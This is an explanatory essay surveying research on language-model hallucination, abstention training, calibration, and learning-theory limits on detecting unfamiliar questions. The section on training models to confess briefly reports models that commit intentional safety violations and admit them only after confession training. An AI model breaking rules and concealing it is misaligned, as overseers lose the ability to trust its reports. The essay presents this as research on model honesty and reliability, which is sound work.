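In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) to see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, first with no scoring rule and then with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The prompts expressed each penalty as the equivalent reward for abstaining.

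They also tried a simple consistency check. The model answers twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated: alone / with check | Score, penalty of 1 stated: alone / with check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
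| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The check reduced errors in every model, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, 3 or 9, the check improved every model's score. Kalai and colleagues also report an improvement at a penalty of 0, but that result shows the value of a second attempt rather than of abstention, because there they used a different procedure that picked the better of the two answers and never abstained.

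At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues found that the models usually abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough.

Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. The models may have overestimated their chances, or they may have estimated them reasonably and failed to apply the rule; the scores don't show which. In either case, stating the incentive in a prompt was not enough to produce the right behaviour in models trained under other incentives. No model in the experiment was trained with open rubrics, so the results support the proposal more as a way of choosing between models than as a way of teaching them.

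Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge practical limits. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. Sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining also leaves out answers hedged with phrases such as "I would guess", which are often the most useful kind.

### The need for a usable probability

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is an unintended result of training objectives and evaluation incentives, not an inherent defect of language models. In OpenAI's summary, they add that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They don't expect perfect accuracy, since some questions have no available answer.

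The condition "when it is uncertain" is essential because a model needs a usable estimate of p, its chance of being right, to follow the threshold rule. The rule doesn't provide that estimate. Terven and colleagues say that their reward creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model has an accurate estimate of its probability of success.

Training can improve the estimate. Terven and colleagues trained a separate selector on 8,000 trivia answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, each marked right or wrong. The selector estimates how likely an answer is to be right and releases it only if the estimate exceeds the threshold. They compared the selector with Qwen3-14B's own judgement of each answer, calibrated on other trivia questions.

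Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, the selector released answers to 31% of 2,000 new trivia questions, compared with 20% for the model's own judgement. The share of released answers that were wrong fell from 23% to 14.5%. The selector also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85, up from 0.78.

The results were worse on 500 questions from Google searches. The selector's AUROC was still better than that of the model's own judgement (0.79 against 0.65), but 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and its average score was slightly below zero. Its probabilities, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated only on trivia, were too high for these questions. Automatic marking had rejected some valid answers, but correcting a sample of them did not raise the score above zero.

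The incentive argument is therefore strongest where a model has a good estimate of its chances and guesses anyway, as GPT-5-mini did when the prompt told it to guess. It is weaker where the estimate is wrong. A model that assigns a 95% chance to a wrong date will answer even at a penalty of 9, because answering still raises its expected score.

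## The view that abstention training reaches only doubt a model already has

On a more pessimistic view than Kalai's, confident errors are a problem for all abstention training, whatever the penalty. Training can connect the words "I don't know" to doubt already present in the model, but it can't produce doubt about an error the model can't distinguish from knowledge. Yona and colleagues come closest to defending this view in full, though the basic argument doesn't depend on their data.

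### Questions, labels and something to recognize

An unknown unknown is relative to a particular system, so developers can look up many facts that their model lacks and use them as examples in abstention training. They cannot include questions that nobody thinks of. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found facts that a model lacked automatically. They collected 170 answers to each question from PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then trained the model on a set in which half the facts were unknown. When they replaced the answers for unknown facts with "I don't know", the model attempted 59% of new questions and got 62% of those right. When they kept the real answers, it attempted every question and got 43% right. Relabelling cut wrong answers from 57% of all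 questions to 22%, and right answers from 43% to 36%.

Developers can do this for anything they can check, so the objection holds only for gaps in knowledge that everybody shares. Doctors did not learn until the 1980s that a bacterium was often responsible for stomach ulcers. In 1970, an examiner would probably have accepted "stress" as the cause of most ulcers, and no answer key would have listed "I don't know" as the correct answer.

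The examples are useful only if the model can generalize from them to new questions. Memorizing a list of facts it doesn't know will not help with a fact that isn't on the list. The model has to find some feature that tends to distinguish the questions it is about to get wrong from those it is about to get right.

A model's decision to abstain may well depend on its own uncertainty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-4o gave a lower probability to abstaining when it had been more confident in its earlier choice of answer. Question difficulty made a difference of only 3.8 percentage points between the easiest and hardest items.

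The feature can also be in the question itself. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) compared four versions of a model on claims that rested on bad reasoning, such as mistaking a common cause for a direct one. One version, trained by reward, refused to go along with the claim and named the specific flaw in every trial, while the others refused at most 25% of the time. It wrongly refused only 1.1% of 281 sound claims. Training can evidently teach a model to notice problems it used to miss. But these flaws were present in the text, whereas a question about an unrecorded birthday can look just like a question about a recorded one.

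A model may produce some wrong answers with the same confidence and the same sort of internal activity as right ones. In those cases, training has no distinguishing feature to link to the response "I don't know."

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions ten times each. The model gets 700 right every time. On another 200 it gives wrong answers that vary between attempts, and on the remaining 100 it gives the same wrong answer every time.

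Without an answer key, the developer can attach "I don't know" to the 200 questions on which the model's answers disagree. If the model learns this perfectly, it will answer 800 of the next 1,000 similar questions and get 100 of those wrong, so its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 30% to 12.5%. The labels don't reduce the 100 confident errors, and they may make matters worse by marking those questions as ones the model should answer.

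With an answer key, the developer can label the 100 confident errors too. The model could memorize those labels, but it can recognize confident errors on new questions only if they share a feature that right answers lack. If they don't, the model will get 700 of 800 new questions right but have no way to tell which ones, so the best it can do is give each answer an 87.5% chance of being right.

A penalty for errors doesn't help a model distinguish the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong if it is equally confident about all of them. Suppose it has an 87.5% chance of being right on each of 800 questions. By the threshold rule, if the penalty is below 7 points, it should answer all 800, and it makes 100 errors. If the penalty is above 7, it should decline all 800, including the 700 it would have got right.

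Suppose that 60 of the confident errors are about the birth years of minor footballers, and the model consistently answers another 40 such questions correctly. It can learn from the answer key that its answers about minor footballers are right only 40% of the time, however certain they seem. With a penalty of 1, it will decline all 100 questions, which removes 60 errors and 40 right answers.

| Labels used in training (penalty of 1) | Answered | Right | Wrong |
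|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Disagreement | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Answer key, confident errors have nothing in common | 800 | 700 | 100 |
| Answer key, 60 confident errors are about footballers | 700 | 660 | 40 |

The footballers are an exception to the view that training only brings out existing doubt, because the model had no doubt about them until training with the answer key created some. But the new doubt applies to every question about a minor footballer, including those the model would have got right, and it doesn't affect the other 40 confident errors.

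### How visible confident errors are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors like these in four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's main answer. On science and trivia questions, disagreement among samples separated other errors from right answers well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about chance or worse. It can fall below 0.5 because the samples sometimes vary even when the main answer is right, which gives the right answer a lower confidence score than the repeated error.

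Detection improved when Tan and colleagues used an answer key to train a small classifier on the models' internal activity. The classifier detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, which fell to between 0.69 and 0.79 when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. Real confident errors are therefore easier to distinguish from correct answers than the 100 in the example, but the classifier would still miss many.

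Self-consistent errors may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain as models get larger. In two families of models ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Later training can also add to them. Huang and colleagues found in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) that confident errors grew over the successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model.

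Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested more directly whether abstention training finds anything beyond existing doubt. They compared models trained with the three-way reward from *TruthRL* against the same models before that training, with a separate program withholding the answers on which samples disagreed most. Both versions answered the same share of questions, c. The share of those answers that are wrong is then

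r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

where r₀ is the original model's error rate, G_ans is the net number of errors that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the example, labelling by disagreement gives 0.3/0.8 − 0 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.125, or 12.5%, as before.

Averaged over three models and three question sets, G_dis was 84.3% for the trained models and 84.6% for disagreement in the untrained ones. Reinforcement learning with an answer key was therefore no more accurate at selecting which questions to decline than a method that only measures doubt already present. The trained models still made fewer errors, because they had become better at answering. These results are good evidence for the pessimistic view, although the averages don't show that the two methods declined the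 same questions, and all three models were small.

Changing the reward made little difference either. When the researchers retrained the models with abstention worth −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine cases.

### The cost of removing errors

Yona and colleagues argue more broadly that language models have become more accurate on factual questions mostly by storing more facts, and much less by getting better at telling which facts they have. They cite 2025 scores on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most leading models rarely declined a question and made many errors, while the models that often declined gave fewer right answers. None combined high accuracy with few errors.

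These scores fit the argument but don't establish it. Models that could tell their errors from their correct answers quite well would show the same pattern if developers had rewarded them for guessing, as Kalai and colleagues believe. The AUROC values of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in published work are better evidence, because they measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whether or not the model acts on that confidence.

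To show what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has well-calibrated confidence. They then withheld its least confident answers until it answered only 5% of all questions wrong.

| AUROC | Right answers lost |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 52% |
| 0.85 | About 28% |
| 0.95 or more | Less than 5% |

In the top row, a model facing 1,000 questions would go from 750 right answers and 250 wrong ones to 360 right and 50 wrong, and would decline the other 590. About one in eight of its remaining answers would still be wrong.

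The number of right answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how its confidence scores are distributed, which AUROC doesn't capture. In the example with 1,000 questions, agreement among answers has an AUROC of 0.83, because it separates 200 of the 300 errors perfectly from the right answers and gives the other 100 the same score as the right answers. The model can cut its errors from 30% of all questions to 10% without losing any right answers, but going from 10% to 5% would mean losing half of them. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off instead of quoting a single score, which seems wise.

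They only conjecture that models cannot discriminate much better than this. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) cites conflicting studies on how well models can judge their own answers.

### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

If removing errors costs so many right answers, a model could instead give its uncertain answers and say that they are uncertain. Yona and colleagues call this *faithful uncertainty*. They measure a model's internal confidence in a claim by asking the question repeatedly:

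confidence = 1 − share of repeated answers that contradict the claim

They compare this with the claim's *decisiveness*, which is the probability a reader would assign the claim from its wording alone. The faithfulness of a reply is 1 minus the average difference between the two.

By this measure, each of DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Adam Kalai's birthday has a confidence of one third. If the model answers "3 July" without a hedge and a reader takes the date as certain, the reply scores 0.33. If it answers "I'm not sure, but possibly 3 July" and the reader gives the date a 35% chance, the reply scores 0.98, even though the date is wrong in both replies.

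This target is useful because developers can compute it without an answer key. It depends only on what the model would say if asked again. Leading models also have plenty of room to improve. They typically get 0.5 to 0.7 on an adjusted version of the score, where 0.5 means that a model's wording is unrelated to its confidence. One risk is that a model will learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names somebody obscure, instead of drawing on its own uncertainty.

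Faithful uncertainty would turn the 200 varying errors in the example, which are the model's known unknowns, into hedged guesses. It would leave the 100 confident errors, its unknown unknowns, as they are, and a model that stated them flatly would get a perfect score. Yona and colleagues accept this. They call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only adding knowledge can fix them.

### Labels that go out of date

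"I don't know" is a correct label only while the model can't answer the question, and training changes which questions it can answer. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on exam questions it already answered well. Among questions where the model had given the right option less than a 50% chance, that chance rose for 69%, though not always by enough to make the answer right. Labels from before the training would teach the model to decline some questions it could now answer, which Yona and colleagues call hallucinated uncertainty.

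Zhu and colleagues also found that many questions labelled "I don't know" had almost the same internal representation as questions labelled with an answer. They blame these contradictory labels for making models refuse too often. To fix this, they run a trial round of training, discard the questions on which the model's wrong answers improve, and attach "I don't know" to the least certain of those that remain. This should reduce needless refusals, but it does so by leaving most confident errors out of the abstention examples.

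Labels can also go out of date in the opposite direction, when training on new facts damages old ones. Gekhman and colleagues found that PaLM 2-S was slow to learn facts it had not known before, and that its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. A simple formula fitted the results closely:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

Here accuracy is the percentage of new questions answered correctly. K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to give, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. In practice, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

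Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was probably learning a habit of giving answers it had no basis for. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues later found a different main cause. They taught a small model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If the model had been learning to guess, both should have done similar damage. But training on a million realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places it had known by 39 percentage points, while the codes never lowered it by more than 4. New facts apparently interfere with old facts about similar things.

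In a related experiment with real facts, Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2 by keeping the model's output close to an earlier copy's. Without such precautions, training may cause the model to get facts wrong that the developer had marked as known, and using the old labels will still encourage it to answer.

Reinforcement learning largely avoids stale labels because it scores the answers the model is currently giving.

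### Training models to confess

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to confess when they had done something wrong. Yona and colleagues write that the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but that this ability did not transfer to hallucinations. From this they infer that a model cannot learn to report an error it doesn't represent internally.

That would explain the difference for confident errors. A model that deliberately breaks a rule has information about the rule and what it did, whereas a model that confidently gives a wrong date has no sign of the error to report. But many hallucinations are more like the birthday guesses, where the model's answers already show doubt. If models also failed to confess to those, the missing signal can't be the whole explanation, and the training may not have taught them to use the signal they had.

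### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can be confidently wrong even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. *HACK* (2025) found that when models answered incorrectly despite having the relevant knowledge, they gave 9% to 43% of those wrong answers with high certainty. In such cases, better training might bring out the right answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when shown the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which asked for it in reverse. A direct question might ask where the band Oasis played its first show, and a reversed one might ask which band played its first show at that club.

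GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. When models designed for reasoning used it, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they had not stored.

This paper, which Yona also co-wrote, qualifies the claim that progress comes from storing more facts. The claim seems right about the past. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for instance, the share of facts that a model neither had stored nor could work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. But the largest models have little left to store, at least among facts prominent enough for Wikipedia, so further gains may have to come from better recall.

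Abstention training can therefore use more signs of doubt than the example of 1,000 questions suggests. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times without reasoning and a different one after reasoning, the change is a sign of doubt that the first ten answers did not show. Yona and colleagues are sceptical of the stronger hope that models have a general internal marker of truth that covers every rare fact.

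Reasoning also takes time and money, and Calderon and colleagues note that a model can decide when to use it only if it recognizes that its immediate answer may be wrong. A developer could avoid that problem by making the model reason about every question, but even with reasoning, the leading models failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

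## Whether any learner can tell that a question lies outside its training

The pessimistic view of abstention training might apply only to current language models or to anything that learns from examples. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a program can infer from data, gives a general reason why no learner can detect all the gaps in its knowledge unaided. It also identifies extra assumptions and information that would let a learner detect some of them.

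### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a botanist tests the seeds of an alpine plant at two temperatures, and they germinate at 5°C but not at 3°C. Many hypotheses fit these results. The seeds might germinate at any temperature above 4°C, or only between 4°C and 9°C because more warmth kills them.

A program that learns from the botanist's results receives the same data in both worlds, so it gives the same answer for 10°C with the same confidence. That answer is wrong in one of the worlds. The program can avoid the error by abstaining, but it then withholds the obvious answer in the world where that answer is right.

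The same argument applies to every temperature she has not tested. Whatever the program predicts there, some possible world fits her results but contradicts the prediction. A learner that allowed for every such world could answer only the questions in its training data. Any guarantee about new questions therefore requires assuming in advance that some of these worlds are not the real one. The training data cannot justify that assumption, because all of these worlds fit the data equally well.

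### Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases

The oldest theory of abstention avoids this difficulty by assuming that the relevant probabilities are already known. Chow, who worked on machines that read characters, analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The machine should reject an input x if

max P(class | x) < 1 − r

where r is the highest risk of error that its users will accept. If r is 10%, the machine should reject a smudged mark that has a 70% chance of being a 1 and a 30% chance of being a 7. This is the same rule as Kalai's threshold for answering, expressed as a risk of error.

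When the probabilities are correct, no rule rejects fewer inputs for the same error rate than a single threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that this fails when the probabilities are estimated with errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could correct for a machine that gives 7s too high a probability. But a machine trained only on the ten digits would still divide all its probability among them and leave none for a Greek letter, just as the doctor had none for the third disease.

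### Answering only where the surviving rules agree

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe a learner that starts with a set of candidate rules, one of which is true. It discards every rule that gets a training example wrong, and answers a new question only if all the remaining rules agree. Since the true rule always remains, the learner never gives a wrong answer, even to a question quite unlike its training examples.

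Suppose the botanist's candidate rules all say that the seeds germinate above a certain temperature and fail below it. Her results rule out every threshold except those between 3°C and 5°C. The remaining rules all predict failure at 2°C and germination at 10°C, but they disagree about 4°C. The learner therefore abstains between 3°C and 5°C and answers everywhere else.

If the seeds actually fail again above 9°C, none of her candidates is true. The survivors still agree about 10°C, so the learner confidently predicts germination and is wrong. More tests between 3°C and 5°C would narrow the range where it abstains but would not affect this error. She could avoid it by considering more kinds of rule, at the cost of answering fewer questions:

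| Candidate rules | Where the learner answers | Result at 10°C |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds germinate above one threshold | Up to 3°C, and from 5°C upwards | Wrong answer |
| Seeds germinate within one range | Up to 3°C, and at 5°C | Abstains |
| Any pattern at all | At 3°C and 5°C only | Abstains |

El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no strategy can answer more questions than theirs and still be guaranteed to make no errors. Suppose another strategy answers at 4°C, where theirs does not. At least one surviving rule contradicts that answer. If that rule were true, the botanist could have obtained exactly the same results, and the answer would be wrong. This is the two-worlds argument restricted to worlds in the candidate set.

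They also calculate how often the learner will answer when new questions come from the same source as the training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

share of questions answered ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of candidate rules and m is the number of training examples. With 100 candidates and 1,000 examples, the learner will answer at least 92.8% of questions, with 95% confidence.

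With infinitely many candidates, there may be no such guarantee. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a case in which the candidates are all the straight lines that could divide a plane, and the inputs lie on two arcs that curve towards each other. However many examples the learner has, it must abstain on practically every new point.

*Agnostic Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2011) drops the assumption that one candidate is perfect. Under a technical condition, a learner that can choose where to abstain can still perform as well as the best candidate. This may not help the botanist. If she rarely deals with temperatures above 9°C, the best threshold rule wrongly predicts germination at 10°C, and a learner that matches it makes the same mistake.

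### Confidence far from the training data

Ordinary neural networks do not keep a set of surviving rules. Training produces a single rule with a confidence attached, and that confidence can increase as inputs move away from the training data. Suppose a model fitted to the botanist's results gives germination at temperature T a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−2(T − 4)))

This is 88% at 5°C and 99.9994% at 10°C, although she has tested nothing above 5°C.

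Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of image classifiers makes confident predictions on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions. Within each region, the score for each class changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

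Take almost any input and multiply it by an increasing number α. The result eventually stays in one region, where some class k takes the lead. The network's probability for k is

1 / (1 + Σ e^(−(cα + d)))

where the sum runs over the other classes and cα + d is k's lead over each one, with its own c and d. Every c is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero and the probability approaches 1.

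Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, only delays this overconfidence until inputs are farther from the training data. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't help either, because the network's confidence is high. But the problem comes from the network's design, not from learning itself. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on how close an input is to the training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when the input is far away.

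The theorem does not directly cover language models, whose input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, or ordinary images, whose pixel values have upper and lower limits. Hein and colleagues therefore tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained a second version to give every class equal probability on images of random noise, including noise adjusted to make the network confident. The table gives the average probability of the top class.

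| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Photographs of other kinds of things | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, the network's confidence in its top answer cannot fall below 10%. The noise training carried over to house numbers but not to other photographs, which look much more like the network's training images. A developer who tested only noise and house numbers would have overestimated the method.

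More recent work makes large networks behave a little more like El-Yaniv and Wiener's learner. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, varies a trained network's parameters only in directions that leave its output on the training data roughly unchanged. If the output on a new input then varies widely, the training data did not settle the answer. Miani reports better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than with established methods, and argues that larger models and datasets reduce false confidence but don't eliminate it. The method still compares only versions of the same network, so they can all agree and be wrong if none of them can represent the truth.

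### Foreign images that a model rates as more likely

A generative model can estimate how probable an input is, whereas a classifier's confidence is about its answer. Researchers had long hoped to use generative models to screen inputs, by refusing any to which the model assigned a low probability. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this can fail badly.

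A model trained on CIFAR-10 used an average of 3.46 bits to encode each value in new CIFAR-10 photographs, but only 2.39 bits for images of house numbers, which it had never seen. Fewer bits mean a higher probability. Each image contains 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits per image, which makes the house numbers roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times more probable under the model.

The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing and shown handwritten digits. It also happened with other types of generative model, including one that predicts each pixel from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens. In the reverse case, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely.

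A biased coin shows how a foreign input can be more probable than a normal one. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a run of 100 heads is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But that run would be a good reason to suspect that somebody had switched the coin, so a high probability doesn't make an input typical of its source. Nalisnick and colleagues could explain the result for a simplified version of their model, using the averages and variances of the pixel values and the curvature of the model's probability function.

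Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) extend this line of work to language models in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. They treat hallucination as a hypothesis to test statistically, compare detecting it to detecting unfamiliar inputs, and adapt methods for running several tests at once.

### When a learner can be taught to detect unfamiliar inputs

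A simple case suggests that even a better method could not always succeed using only familiar examples. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and half of all future inputs will be foreign. If the foreign inputs fall between 20 and 30, the best detector flags everything above 10. If they fall between 4 and 5, the best detector flags everything in that range, which catches every foreign input but also rejects a tenth of the familiar ones. The training data is the same in both cases, so a learner can't use it to determine which detector is better.

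Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study the general question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They identify a necessary condition for learning such detection and use it to prove that detection is impossible in several settings. They also note that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. In the example, detection would be easy if foreign inputs never fell between 0 and 10.

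Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They distinguish uniform learnability, where the same number of examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform standard. This is progress, but a developer who doesn't know which case applies may not know whether the learner has seen enough examples.

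### Looking at the new inputs before answering

The learner has a better chance if it receives a batch of new inputs, even without the correct answers. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a program trained before 2019 to find abnormalities in lung scans. The program might classify each scan of a patient with COVID-19 as normal, but a large group of similar, slightly unusual scans would be suspicious.

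Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule on the labelled examples in the usual way.
2. Look for another candidate rule that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain wherever the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat until no such candidate remains.

Suppose other growers send the botanist a list of temperatures at which they plan to sow, many of them close to 10°C. If her candidates include every possible range, one range that fits her results stops at 7°C and another continues past 10°C, so the algorithm abstains near 10°C. If her candidates are only thresholds, all those that fit her results give the same prediction at 10°C, and the algorithm makes the same confident error as before.

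Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm gives wrong answers to at most 2ε of the new inputs and abstains on at most ε of inputs from the original source, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here n is the number of labelled examples, and there are equally many unlabelled new inputs. The value d measures how flexible the candidate rules are, and is 2 for ranges on a line. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the algorithm makes errors on at most 8.9% of new inputs and rejects at most 4.5% of familiar ones.

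The guarantee puts no fixed limit on how many *new* inputs the algorithm rejects. This is reasonable, since the new inputs may have nothing in common with the old ones. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the new inputs after studying the trained rule. No learner could achieve this without seeing the batch, because the adversary could find one error and repeat it thousands of times.

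For very flexible rules, though, the guarantee requires a lot of data. If d is a million, ε stays above 100% until there are about 160 million labelled examples. The true rule must also be one of the candidates and stay the same for the new inputs. If the best candidate is wrong about a small share η of both old and new inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and needless rejections much below √η. If η is 1%, that total could be on the order of 10%.

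The method can still work on a small scale. Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case letters and tested it on a mix of lower-case and capital letters. A version of the algorithm that used no labels to choose what to reject achieved high accuracy, and most of its rejections were capitals. They also suggest running such checks after the fact, for example once a day. A chatbot's developer could do something similar with users' questions, which arrive in large numbers without correct answers.

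### Detecting hallucinations from true statements alone

Some impossibility results for language models concern whether errors are inevitable, which is a separate question from whether a model can tell that a question lies outside its training. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) take a list of models and construct a set of correct answers that contradicts the first model on one question, the second model on another, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong about something. But the construction counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't rule out a model recognizing the question and abstaining.

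In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) describe each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it. A detector must decide whether a model ever produces a falsehood. It receives the true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It succeeds if its verdict eventually becomes correct and stays correct.

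"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a detector trained only on true statements can recognize false ones exactly when a learner could work out from those true statements which world it was in. Earlier results by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin show that a learner usually cannot do this.

To see why, suppose the possible statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true, or only the first n are true for some unknown n. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are true. Now suppose there is a detector that always succeeds:

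1. Give it statement 1 over and over. If only statement 1 is true, the model hallucinates, so the detector must eventually reach that verdict.
2. Then give it statement 2 over and over. If only the first two are true, it must reach the same verdict again.
3. Continue with statement 3, statement 4 and so on without end.

Every statement eventually appears, so the detector's input is one it could also receive in a world where all the statements are true. The model never hallucinates in that world, but the detector wrongly concludes infinitely often that it does, so no such detector can exist.

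Karbasi and colleagues use a different example, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. They say that no detector exists for this case, but they appear to be mistaken, because the smallest number received so far will eventually be the unknown number. Their general theorem does not depend on the example.

But the detector can succeed for any countable collection of worlds if it also receives false statements, labelled as false. It checks whether the model produces any of them. If only the first n statements are true, statement n + 1 will eventually arrive labelled false. The model produces that statement, so the detector gives the right verdict from then on.

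Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. The support seems fairly weak, because their detector doesn't generalize from labelled errors and can detect others only once somebody has labelled them. Its failure to find a hallucination never proves that a model has none. It also classifies the model as a whole, whereas a user wants to know about one answer. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

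Experiments provide better evidence that labelled errors help. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the rewards follow the scoring rule behind Kalai's threshold, with c points for abstaining or another safe fallback. Standard reinforcement learning with these rewards sometimes produced a model that always abstained. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing

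(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The first logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so training keeps pushing the model to solve problems even when it nearly always abstains. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Nobody had to mark in advance which problems were too hard, but the model had to learn from problems with checkable answers. The result is evidence about new problems only to the extent that they resemble the training problems.

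### The assumptions that buy detection

How reasonable these assumptions are depends on what is missing. For missing facts, such as unrecorded birthdays, a developer can often assume that later questions will come from the same source as the labelled ones, but the model's errors must still share some recognizable feature.

The assumption fails for a kind of question that was missing from the abstention training. A batch of unlabelled user questions may reveal the gap, but only if the model could have learned another rule that fits the same training data and treats the new questions differently. If all the rules that fit the training data agree on the new questions, the algorithm has no basis for abstaining.

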